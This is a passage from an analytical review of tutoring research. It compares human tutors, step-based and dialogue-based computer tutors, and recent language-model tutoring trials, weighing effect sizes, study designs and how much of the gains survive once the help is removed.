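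Step-based programs would then be slightly ahead of human tutors, 0.76 to 0.68. But this comparison is also indirect. In ten experiments that tested both, human tutors did 0.21 better on average, and three of the ten results were reliable. If there were no real difference and the experiments were independent, three or more reliable results out of ten would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Equating "human" with "step" therefore slightly overstates how effective the programs are.

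The sign is easy to misread because many of these experiments were small. With 20 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically reliable. An experiment would need about 360 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21. LearnLab's *Plateau study* describes an experiment in which human tutors had an effect of 1.31 over normal homework and a step-based program had one of 1.01, and the difference of 0.30 counted as not reliable.

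The same caution applies to the plateau below the step. None of the eleven comparisons between substep-based and step-based systems was statistically reliable, but their average effect size of 0.16 is about half the effect of answer-based programs over no tutoring. If each experiment had 20 students per group, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.19, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 0.35. These results support the claim that going below the step adds little on average, but they do not rule out a benefit.

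Ma and colleagues' results show how much depends on what the comparison students receive:

| Comparison group | Number of studies | Advantage of intelligent tutoring systems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other computer-based instruction | 15 | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| Large-group teaching | 66 | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| Textbook or workbook | 17 | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Small-group teaching | 4 | 0.05 | −0.50 to 0.61 |
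| One human tutor per student | 5 | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |

In a separate set of nine comparisons with students who had no instruction, the advantage was 1.23. The five studies with individual human tutors included a total of 404 students, and the confidence interval runs from a human lead of 0.31 to a computer lead of 0.10. Under the old belief, human tutors would have led by a full standard deviation.

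In a meta-analysis of studies with college students, Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu (2014) found human tutors ahead by 0.25. Kulik and Fletcher cite this result without a caveat, but Ma and colleagues point out that it comes from three studies and is not statistically significant. The reviews cover much of the same literature, so their estimates are not independent. Still, they all found human tutors slightly ahead, except in VanLehn's five comparisons with substep-based systems.

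### What other reviewers found

Reviewers disagree much more about the size of the benefit over ordinary teaching. Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports and kept the 50 that met their requirements, which included having a conventionally taught comparison group. The median effect was 0.66, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. Students who used a computer tutor scored higher than the comparison group in 46 of the 50.

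The average effect fell as studies got larger, from 0.78 in those with up to 80 participants to 0.53 in those with 81 to 250 and 0.30 in those with more than 250. But most of the large studies used standardized tests to evaluate the Cognitive Tutor in American schools, so it is hard to separate the influence of sample size from that of the program, the subject or the test.

Kulik and Fletcher think the type of test matters most. Their best evidence comes from studies that gave the same students both locally written and standardized tests. In a 1997 study of an early algebra tutor, Koedinger and colleagues found an effect of 0.99 on locally written problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardized multiple-choice tests. Corbett found the same pattern in two later studies of the Cognitive Tutor, with effects of 0.71 and 0.18 for seventh graders and 0.28 and 0.13 for eighth graders. Differences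 between schools or versions of the program cannot explain these gaps, since each pair of results comes from the same study.

Local tests favor a program partly because they are narrow, but the people who wrote them may also have unintentionally slanted them towards it. Kulik and Fletcher want researchers to use both local and standardized tests. They read the evidence as showing that the tutors improve the problem-solving they are designed to teach, without weakening the skills that standardized tests measure. That is less reassuring for a school that cares about its state test results.

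Ma and colleagues did not find this pattern in their larger collection of 107 effects from 14,321 students. The average effect was 0.41 on researcher-developed tests and 0.42 on standardized ones. The overall average was also 0.41, or 0.43 if every study counts equally. The two reviews' findings may differ because the nine standardized-test studies in Kulik and Fletcher's review were mostly large evaluations of the Cognitive Tutor, so the 0.13 may partly reflect how that program performs in ordinary classrooms. But that would not explain the results for students who took both kinds of test, and those results seem the better guide to how much the choice of test matters.

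Ma and colleagues found that study design may matter. Studies that assigned students at random had an average effect of 0.31, compared with 0.54 for studies that neither randomized nor adjusted for initial differences between the groups. The variation across designs just missed statistical significance, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if some of the benefit came from stronger students ending up with the computer tutor.

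The least favorable estimates come from school mathematics. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's 2013 review of 26 reports, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, compared these systems with regular classroom teaching. The systems' average advantage was 0.05 when the researchers assumed that every study estimates one true effect, and 0.09 when they allowed the effect to differ between studies. Only the 0.05 was reliably above zero. In studies that adjusted for students' earlier scores or similar differences, the average was 0.01. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of college studies found a much higher average of 0.35.

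Kulik and Fletcher object that the school review included several answer-based programs and some studies whose groups were far apart before teaching began. In the 18 studies of school mathematics in their own review, the average effect was 0.40. It was 0.72 for the seven studies with local tests, 0.10 for the eight with standardized tests and 0.45 for the three with both. The two pairs of reviewers nearly agree about standardized tests, and much of their disagreement is about whether gains on local tests should count.

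How schools use a program also matters. Kulik and Fletcher describe a trial by Pane and colleagues in which the Cognitive Tutor had an effect of −0.06 in the first year and 0.20 in the second, with nearly 10,000 students each year. In an earlier geometry study, students whose teacher had experience with the program gained 0.96, while students of two teachers new to it did slightly worse than the comparison group. The experienced teacher walked around the room helping students who were stuck, while the new teachers treated the program as their replacement and marked papers. du Boulay (2016), commenting on Pane and colleagues' work, notes that nobody had strongly controlled how classrooms used the tutors.

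### Which part of "nearly as effective" survives

In direct comparisons, human tutors outperform step-based programs by about 0.2 standard deviations, and no review found an average lead of more than 0.25. These results contradict the belief that human tutors are one standard deviation better than intelligent tutoring systems. "Nearly as effective as human tutoring" is a fair description of these experiments if it refers to the difference in effectiveness between human tutors and step-based programs.

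VanLehn's finding is much weaker as a claim about how much intelligent tutoring systems or human tutors achieve. An effect of 0.76 is too high for intelligent tutoring systems in general. Even studies with conventional comparison groups average about 0.6, and most of those used local tests. Kulik and Fletcher's 0.13 for standardized tests is close to the 0.16 that Kraft and colleagues estimated for large programmes of human tutoring. The two sets of studies are too different to show which kind of tutoring is better, but a school should not expect an effect of 0.76 from either.

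Kulik and Fletcher go further than VanLehn and say that intelligent tutoring systems typically outdo human tutors. They compare their median of 0.66 with a median of 0.40 from five reviews of human tutoring. This repeats the mistake they found in VanLehn's figures for substep-based systems, because the two medians come from different experiments with different tests and comparison groups. Three of the five reviews also covered peer tutoring, in which students teach other students. The direct comparisons with adult tutors do not support the claim.

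The near-equality also has limits. Ma and colleagues observe that developers usually test a program on the goals they built it to meet, which favors tasks that suit a computer. They add that such projects plan lessons in more detail than most teachers can, which may account for some of the benefit. VanLehn's review covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where experts can list the correct steps in advance, so it offers little evidence about tutoring in subjects where they cannot.

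Moving from answer-based to step-based tutoring probably helps, with an effect size of roughly 0.3 to 0.45, though little of the evidence separates grain size from other differences between programs. Using a grain finer than the step adds little on average, but some students can still benefit a great deal. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) found this in *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* with beginners who studied material written for people who had already taken college physics.

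## The physics dialogue experiments: when finer interaction helps

In seven experiments with about 520 college students, VanLehn and colleagues tested the interaction hypothesis, which holds that one-to-one tutoring in ordinary language teaches more than a less interactive presentation of the same content. Tutored students may learn more just because tutors explain things that a textbook leaves out, so the researchers tried to rule this out by having the tutors and the reading materials cover the same physics. When they began in 1999, they assumed the hypothesis was essentially correct and mainly wanted to compare two computer tutors.

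### Four ways to repair an essay

The students answered qualitative physics questions, which call for an explanation instead of a calculation. In one question, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and the student has to say which vehicle feels the greater force and which changes its motion more. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but the car's motion changes more because the same force accelerates a lighter object more. The researchers broke each ideal answer into the points that a good essay should contain, an average of 4.6 per problem, and these points are the steps of the task. They also listed the misconceptions they expected, such as the belief that heavier objects exert more force.

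For each question, the student typed an essay, worked on its flaws and then read the ideal answer. The main conditions differed only in how students worked on the flaws. Some exchanged typed messages with a human tutor, a physics instructor told to draw out every point and avoid lecturing. Others used one of two conversational programs. Why2-Atlas picked a flaw and asked a prepared series of questions leading to the missing point. If a student doubted that the car exerts a force on the truck, the program asked whether the car could dent the truck, then returned to the main series. Why2-AutoTutor compared the student's words statistically with the expected points and gave hints until the student had stated each one. The remaining students read "minilessons", in which the researchers had rewritten Why2-Atlas's questions and answers as plain statements, and then revised their essays.

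The minilesson software did not analyse students' essays. Every student read the same minilessons, which covered every flaw the researchers had anticipated, and had to work out which ones applied. LearnLab inaccurately describes the minilessons as a simple step-based tutor that displayed a text for each missing or incorrect step. A tie between dialogue and minilessons would be a stronger result than the interaction plateau, because it would mean that students did just as well when nobody told them which step was wrong.

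### Where dialogue tied with reading

In the table, "prepared" students had taken college physics or were well into a course, and "beginners" had never taken it.

| Experiment | Students | Material written for | Number of students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepared | Prepared students | 86 | Human tutors, both programs and minilessons tied |
| 2 | Prepared | Textbook readers or prepared students | 67 | Why2-AutoTutor beat a textbook by 1.02; the textbook tied with no teaching |
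| 3 | Prepared | Prepared students, half as many problems | 62 | Why2-AutoTutor slightly ahead of minilessons, not reliably |
| 4 | Beginners | Prepared students | 54 | Human tutors beat minilessons by 0.80 when typing and 1.64 when speaking |
| 5 | Beginners | Prepared students, half as many problems | 84 | No reliable difference overall |
| 6 and 7 | Beginners | Beginners | 167 | Both programs, minilessons and text alone tied on most tests |

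In Experiment 1, average scores on the multiple-choice test, adjusted for what students knew beforehand, were between 76 and 79 percent in all four conditions. The minilesson readers had the highest average and finished in about an hour, while students with a human tutor took two hours and students using a program took about three.

The groups had only about 20 students each. VanLehn and colleagues calculate that they had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, so they could rule out an effect close to the size Bloom claimed. They could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the advantage of human tutors over step-based programs in VanLehn's later review.

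The results of Experiment 3 are more compatible with a small benefit from dialogue. The researchers added a test a week later and essay questions that were less like the training problems, in case dialogue gave students a deeper understanding that the first tests had missed. Students who used Why2-AutoTutor scored higher than those who read text on 14 of 17 measures, though none of the differences was reliable by itself. On the immediate multiple-choice test, the Why2-AutoTutor students averaged 72 percent and the readers 66, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. All 17 measures come from the same 62 students, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

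Students who read a textbook in Experiment 2 did surprisingly badly. They averaged 61 percent, the same as students who had no teaching. The passages came from a popular physics textbook and covered the right principles, but they were less coherent than the minilessons and spent more time introducing ideas than applying them. The textbook readers also didn't have to answer questions during training, but this seems to have mattered less than what they read. Some students in Experiment 6 read the minilessons and model answers without writing anything and did as well as everyone else.

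### The beginners who needed a tutor

Experiment 4 used the problems and tests of Experiment 1 with students who had never taken college physics. They read a ten-page introduction and then either studied the minilessons or worked with a human tutor, some by typing and some by talking across a partition. Those who studied the minilessons averaged 57 percent on the multiple-choice test, those who typed with a tutor 66 percent, and those who talked with one 74 percent. The tutored students did better even though 25 of them skipped at least one of the ten problems because they ran out of time or energy.

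Typed tutoring made no difference to prepared students in Experiment 1, but it had an effect of 0.80 in this experiment, which used the same problems and interface. Spoken tutoring had an effect of 1.64, the largest in the series, but this estimate is imprecise because it compares 14 students with 20. Its margin of error is about 0.8 either way. On the essay tests, the typed-dialogue students did not reliably score higher than the readers.

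The tutored students also spent longer on the material. Readers took 85 minutes on average, students in spoken tutoring took 167, and students in typed tutoring took 208, excluding time spent waiting for replies. VanLehn and colleagues argue that the extra time does not explain the spoken group's success, because its time did not differ reliably from the readers'. That argument is weak, since the spoken group's average was almost twice the readers'. Experiment 1 provides better evidence against the time explanation, because its tutored students worked at least twice as long as readers and learned no more.

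Experiment 5 gave beginners a shorter and simpler version of the same material. Human tutors helped only the students with low pretest scores, who averaged 62 percent with a tutor and 46 percent with minilessons. That comparison involves groups of nine and eleven students, and the effect of prior knowledge on the benefit of tutoring did not reach statistical significance.

For Experiments 6 and 7, the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, cut the number of principles, and taught the prerequisites first. The programs then did no better than the minilessons, except that Why2-Atlas was ahead on a fill-in-the-blanks test. The researchers had also dropped the human tutors, because they expected the tutors to reteach any prerequisites that students had not mastered. The advantage of tutoring could therefore have disappeared because the material was easier or because the human tutors were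 gone.

### What a learner can bridge alone

The minilessons include the line "Because the net horizontal force is zero, the horizontal acceleration is zero." A student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration can follow this in one short step, by applying the equation in the horizontal direction. But a beginner who doesn't know the equation sees two unconnected facts and needs somebody to supply the several missing steps between them.

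The size of a step depends on the student. VanLehn and colleagues conclude that tutoring beats reading when the material is too hard for students to follow alone but manageable with help, a range Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. They find little or no advantage when the material suits the student's level.

The explanation fits all seven experiments, but the researchers decided how hard each set of materials was for each group after seeing the results. In a stricter test, researchers would find out in advance which inferences each student can make alone, and then predict who will need a tutor.

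It is also unclear what the tutors supplied. They may have taught background that the minilessons left unexplained, such as treating horizontal and vertical motion separately. They may have kept students' attention by asking questions, which kept them from skimming difficult passages. Or students may learn more from attempting an inference and being corrected than from reading it. Smaller steps are clearly needed only if the problem was missing background. If the problem was skimming, a question about a large step might make students stop and think just as well as questions about smaller ones.

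### Heart physiology, homework and biology

The physics minilessons are a poor stand-in for step-based tutoring because they gave no feedback on individual steps. CIRCSIM is a better one. This program teaches medical students about the reflex that keeps blood pressure steady. Students predict the effects of an event such as a pacemaker malfunction by entering a plus, a minus or a zero in a table for each variable at each stage. Each entry is a step, and the program responds to a wrong entry with a short printed explanation.

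Its successor, CIRCSIM-Tutor, starts a typed conversation about the error instead. According to Evens and Michael, the experienced tutors behind the project were convinced that conversation would better correct students' conceptual errors. In *Learning From a Computer Tutor With Natural Language Capabilities* (2003), 50 first-year medical students learned a significant amount in an hour with CIRCSIM-Tutor. But when Evens and Michael compared the two kinds of correction, students learned about as much from the printed explanations. LearnLab adds that expert human tutors who typed their messages did no better than either program. Only students who just read a text learned significantly less.

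In Reif and Scott's homework experiment, human tutors were 0.30 ahead of a step-based program, but each group had only 15 students and the lead has a margin of error of about 0.7. Two human tutors supervised six students in a room. The program alternated between giving feedback on each step of a student's solution and showing a solution in which the student had to find the wrong steps. LearnLab points out that both kinds of tutoring taught a problem-solving method that students doing ordinary homework may never have seen. This could have inflated both effects, but it would not explain the human tutors' lead over the program.

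A small study by Robert Hausmann, Brett van de Sande and VanLehn tested the plateau directly and did not find it. They divided 21 students among human tutors, the step-based physics tutor Andes, and a version of Andes that gave feedback only on the answer. On the multiple-choice test, the students with full Andes gained less than those with human tutors, though the difference was not quite reliable. They also attempted fewer problems in the 45 minutes, and the researchers suspect that the interface took time to learn. With about seven students per group, the study is weak evidence against the plateau, but it suggests that finer-grained interaction can leave less time for practice.

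The Memphis biology study by Olney and colleagues compared human tutors with Guru, a conversational program modelled on about 50 hours of sessions with ten expert tutors. The human tutors in the experiment were biology majors or recent graduates with one day of training. With both kinds of tutor, students' gains over their pretests shrank by nearly half within two weeks, but the benefit over class teaching lasted. Compared with topics that the same students had covered only in class, Guru's advantage was 0.50 at first and 0.45 later, and the human tutors' was 0.44 and 0.47.

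Because Guru and the human tutors both used dialogue, the experiment doesn't show whether dialogue is better than feedback on steps. Olney and colleagues also object to controlling content in such comparisons. The expert tutors they studied decided what to teach as they went along, so an experiment that makes everyone cover the same material keeps them from using part of their skill. This objection is fair when the experiments are used to judge expert tutors, but researchers still have to hold the content constant to find out whether interaction itself helps.

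### Why human tutors gain little below the step

One possible reason for the plateau is that instructors already choose steps that most students can manage, so a tutor has little left to explain between them. Another is that human tutors could help students between steps but seldom do. VanLehn's review of what tutors do supports the second explanation. Tutors usually know what correct knowledge a student lacks, but they rarely know what false beliefs the student holds or ask questions that would reveal them.

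Tutors don't seem to use such a diagnosis much when they have one, either. In one study, researchers gave tutors detailed information about their students' misconceptions, but the tutors typically taught as before and got no better results. Tutors in another study did become more effective when they learned which correct ideas their students were missing. When a student makes a mistake, most tutors just teach the correct knowledge again, much as CIRCSIM does with its printed explanations.

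Students could make up for this by asking questions, but they ask few. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students preparing for an important course asked about 3.3 substantive questions an hour. High-school students and undergraduates in another study asked 7.7 an hour. Tutors often ask "Do you understand?" instead, but the answers are unreliable because poor learners tend to think they have understood. The students who most need a smaller step are therefore the least likely to ask for one. Among students who studied worked examples, good learners could also say what puzzled them, such as whether to include acceleration due to gravity, while a poor learner might only ask what to do next.

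Getting students to talk more is not enough to fix this. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues trained tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. The students then did most of the talking but, VanLehn and colleagues report, learned no more than before.

### Finer steps chosen by a program

If the plateau exists only because tutors work badly below the step, a tutor that works well there should raise learning above it. *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?* (Chi, Jordan and VanLehn, 2014) tested this with Cordillera, a physics tutor that divides each step into micro-steps. For example, to find the kinetic energy of a falling rock, a student has to choose a principle, write the equation and solve it. At each micro-step, Cordillera either asks the student for the answer or supplies it.

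The researchers compared Andes with three versions of Cordillera that differed only in how they made this choice. The first chose at random. The second followed rules that a program had derived from student data with guidance from human experts. The third followed rules that a program had learned without that guidance, through reinforcement learning, a method that finds which choices lead to good results later. The experiment included 163 students in all.

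Only the version with the unguided, machine-learned rules beat Andes. Its students averaged 64 percent on the final test, adjusted for their earlier scores, compared with 51 percent for Andes students, an effect size of 1.13. The random and expert-guided versions did not differ reliably from Andes. Min Chi and colleagues conclude that micro-steps can make tutoring more effective, but that human tutors may not be good at choosing them.

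An effect of 1.13 is far above the average of 0.16 for substep-based over step-based systems in VanLehn's 2011 review, but Cordillera and Andes differed in more than grain size. Students spent 260 minutes on the training problems with the best version of Cordillera and 116 with Andes. That version still led on five of six measures after a statistical adjustment for time, but such an adjustment is unreliable when the groups' times overlap so little. Unlike Andes, Cordillera also discussed the concepts behind the equations while students solved problems. The researchers also recruited the groups in different years.

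The comparison among the versions of Cordillera is more convincing, because they shared the same scripts and took about the same time. In earlier work, the researchers found that students learned more with the machine-learned rules than with either of the other sets. So it matters which inferences a tutor asks for and which it supplies, even when the grain size is the same. Andes might improve with learned rules too, and Chi and colleagues propose trying that next. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much of Cordillera's lead came from the smaller steps and how much from choosing well among them.

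## Language-model tutors in trials of 2025 and 2026

Cordillera could discuss the reasoning between written steps only where its designers had prepared a script. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no script and can discuss a final answer, a line of working or the reasoning behind a line in whatever words the student uses. A tutor built on one could therefore ask about that reasoning at every step, and perhaps raise learning above the interaction plateau.

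The main recent trials don't directly compare a conversational model with a program that gives feedback on each step. Their comparison students had fixed hints, worked solutions, textbooks or ordinary remedial lessons. But several trials measure how students do both while they have help and afterwards without it.

### Talking through a wrong answer

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the British company Eedi, in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 used Eedi's online mathematics platform in their usual lessons at five UK schools. Every question on the platform has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer is tied to a common misconception. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave some help and then showed the same question again.

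Ninety-one students got a hint written in advance for the misconception behind their answer. The other 74 got a text chat. The platform assigned each chat at random to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. An experienced teacher read every message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

| Percentage of students who were right | Fixed hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
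|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| At least one question in the unit after the help | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

A student who ruled out the first answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time, so even the hints seem to have helped. Students did much better after the chats than after the hints, but the second attempt is a weak test of learning because the student had just discussed that question, and LearnLM was instructed to end the session once the student had resolved the misconception or guessed the right answer.

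In the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last one, the human tutors' lead over the hints fell from about 26 percentage points to 4.5, and LearnLM's fell from about 28 points to 10. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a chat about one topic gives only limited help with the next. LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead of the human tutors, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but does not rule out there being no difference.

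The comparison is also between a teacher alone and a teacher with a model. The supervisors sent 74 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. After the trial, they reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors. But LearnLM had a lot of help in avoiding errors, because its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. Like the step-based programs, it worked from material that experts had prepared.

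LearnLM asked the kind of question that human tutors tend to leave out. One supervisor said she had aimed to identify the misconception herself, whereas the model asked students why they thought their answer was right. It could also ask too many of these questions. The most common reason for editing a draft, accounting for 44 percent of edits, was to adjust the pace so that students did not lose patience. Some students had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking how they had got there.

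The fixed hints responded only to the final answer, so the trial compares answer-based tutoring with dialogue. VanLehn would expect a clear win for dialogue in that comparison, and such a win doesn't show that dialogue beats feedback on steps.

A model can also prompt the tutor instead of the student. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers human tutors three possible replies during a chat. Among 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had these suggestions were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the suggestions were also ten points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. In the earlier experiment by Chi, Siler and colleagues, tutors who prompted instead of explaining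 got no better results, so the gain here may come as much from the quality of the suggested questions as from their number.

### Better practice and a worse exam

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two tutors running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. No human checked the model's messages. "GPT Base" was an ordinary chat window with an instruction to help with the current problem. "GPT Tutor" also had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer. A third group of students had only their textbook and notes. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes the experiment.

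The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups and ran four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

During practice, the textbook group scored 28 out of 100. GPT Base raised scores by 14 points (48 percent) and GPT Tutor by 36 points (127 percent). In the exam, the textbook group scored 32. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5 points lower (17 percent, or about 0.2 standard deviations). Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

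Students who used GPT Tutor were about 1.3 standard deviations ahead in practice, but minutes later, on very similar problems, they had no lead. The estimate for the later problems has a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have detected even a modest benefit.

GPT Base could have done harm by misleading students or by doing their work for them. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked it this question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and got a correct answer only 51 percent of the time. They then checked whether students did worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Reasoning errors, by far the more common kind, made little difference, so the researchers concluded that students had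 mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

That seems likely, though the analysis does not rule out that errors also contributed. For problems on which GPT Base made no mistakes, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is compatible with no loss. It is also unclear what protected the students who used GPT Tutor because, unlike GPT Base, that version both had correct solutions and withheld them.

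Neither group judged its own learning well. GPT Base students did not think they had learned less than the others, and GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

### AI help and a mastery rule in Hamilton County

Anania and Burke never tested tutoring without mastery learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues varied AI help and a mastery rule separately among more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, the students spent one class period on NUMI, a practice program, and took a short test about a week later. Each student practised one of two topics but was tested on both, so the researchers could distinguish gains due to practice from general differences between groups.

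All students saw a video and practice problems. Without AI, a student who made a mistake saw a worked solution. With AI, the program took the student through the solution interactively after a first mistake, and after later mistakes it alternated between doing this and showing the solution. Students could also sometimes ask the program for help getting started, and it would offer two possible first steps, one based on a likely misconception. Both groups could see how to solve the problem, so the comparison is similar to the one between dialogue and minilessons in the physics experiments.

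Under the mastery rule, students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. For students working without AI, the rule led them to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row. A week later, they did no better than students who had been free to move on. This is weak evidence against mastery learning in general, because the rule required much less than the cycle of tests, corrections and retests in the Chicago experiments. But it does show that a short run of correct answers is a poor sign that a student will remember the method.

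AI help had its clearest effect right after mistakes. Among students under the mastery rule, it raised the chance that the next attempt was correct by 8.5 percentage points. Students with AI help needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These comparisons are not fully random, because the AI also affected who made mistakes and when. Some of the benefit also came from the AI's help in getting started. After the researchers adjusted for this, the AI's advantage disappeared after mistakes on the first question and fell from 9.4 to 5.9 points after mistakes on the second.

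On the delayed test, 40.2 percent of the mastery students with AI correctly answered the question on their first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without AI (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised. The three-point gain on a single question is small, and it was the most favorable of several comparisons; students with AI but no mastery rule showed almost no benefit. But practice without AI or the mastery rule improved results on such a question by only about four points, so the AI may have added nearly as much as practice alone did.

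### What remains without the help

All three experiments measured students' success around the time they received help and later, when they worked alone. The table gives each group's lead in percentage points, or in points out of 100 for the Turkish school.

| Comparison | With help or straight after it | Later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor over fixed hint | +25.8 | +4.5 |
| LearnLM over fixed hint | +27.6 | +10.0 |
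| NUMI with AI over NUMI without, mastery students | +8.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT Tutor over textbook | +36.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT Base over textbook | +13.7 | −5.4 |

The lead shrinks in every row, although the sizes are not comparable across rows because the tests differ. The lead may have shrunk in the Eedi trial because the later question was on a new topic, and in Hamilton County because students had a week to forget. Neither explanation fits the Turkish school, where the exam came straight after practice and covered the same kinds of problem. The practice scores there must have depended largely on help the students could not supply themselves.

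Interactive help can therefore fix a student's mistake immediately without teaching the student to avoid the next one. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, answers its title question with a "conditional yes" and warns that neither fluent dialogue nor high ratings for teaching quality are enough. The answer depends partly on whether a study measures immediate performance, retention or the ability to handle new problems.

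The left-hand column is more relevant for someone judging an AI system's answer, because that person still has the help while judging. But the help also has to be correct. According to the statistical model of Bastani and colleagues, students with GPT Base scored 36 points above the textbook group on practice problems that it always got right. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they would have scored about 9 points below that group. Many students evidently could not tell a good solution from a bad one, or did not try to.

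### A tutor that students seldom consulted

NUMI stepped in after a mistake whether or not the student asked, while Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, mostly waited for the student. Khanmigo is designed to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools, also in Hamilton County, in *One Click Away* (2026). Within each school, they randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in mathematics would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. In the other grades, the sessions continued as before.

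The program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, and the researchers estimate that a full year of participation would have raised scores by 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, highlights the higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That estimate is reasonable for students who stayed, but it could be too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

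Both figures combine the effects of Khanmigo and Khan Academy, because the comparison students had neither, though most of the schools used other practice software in at least some of their sessions. To get an idea of the tutor's share, Oreopoulos and Low calculated the gain per hour of practice as 0.0072 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a contribution from the tutor.

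The way students used Khanmigo may explain why any contribution was small. In the second year, 96 percent of students with usable records wrote to it at least once, but the median student contacted it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39 percent of all messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 percent were requests for the answer or replies like "idk", and 9 percent were off topic. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

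The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who replies "6 x 8" when Khanmigo asks where 48 came from is doing what the tutor asked, and the reply shows a step that the answer alone didn't show. Students had very few conversations with Khanmigo after making a mistake, but they typically sent three messages in each, which left some room for such exchanges.

Students rarely ask human tutors questions either, and making Khanmigo easier to find does not seem to have helped. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the chat automatically when an exercise loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote. A tutor that can discuss every inference has little chance to do so if the student has to start the conversation. By comparison, 42 percent of the NUMI students with AI and the mastery rule typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics during a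 single class.

### The average over 37 studies

Khanmigo's effect is far below the average in the research literature. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, updated every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and reports an average effect size of 0.52 (95 percent interval 0.32 to 0.72), down from 0.57 in the previous version. The NUMI experiment cannot be among the 37 studies, because it alone had more than 6,000 students.

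The studies in the pool average only about 160 participants, and in research on human tutoring, effects tend to be much larger in small trials than in large ones. The 12 studies that randomized individual students had an average effect of 0.35. Strohmaier and colleagues found no sign that missing unfavorable studies had inflated their result, but when they allowed for the possibility, the interval widened to 0.00–0.72. They also cite a review of science and mathematics teaching in which a similar correction reduced the effect to 0.08.

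The effects also varied widely around the average. If the studies' true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated spread, about one in nine would be negative. The average effect was 0.68 in studies where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 in the four where it replaced one. This pattern fits the Eedi trial, in which teachers supervised the model, but the studies also differed in other ways.

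Only three of the 37 studies tested students after a delay. Their average effect was 0.72, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.22. These results give no evidence that the benefits fade, but three studies are too few to show much about how long the benefits last.

The meta-analysis also includes a rough comparison between conversation and simpler help. The average effect was 0.54 in the 25 studies where students held a dialogue with the AI, and 0.37 (interval −0.06 to 0.81) in the five where they got answers, explanations or feedback without a particular form of dialogue. A benefit from finer interaction would produce a difference in this direction, but the evidence slightly favors the view that students' purpose in using the AI made no difference.

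## Checking the steps or only the answer of a model's mathematics

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the people training it can score only its final answer (outcome supervision) or each step of its reasoning (process supervision). These methods resemble answer-based and step-based tutoring, and in VanLehn's 2011 review the step-based programs helped students more. But a model's "step" is usually just a line of its solution, which nobody has designed to suit whoever checks it.

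### How a step scorer works

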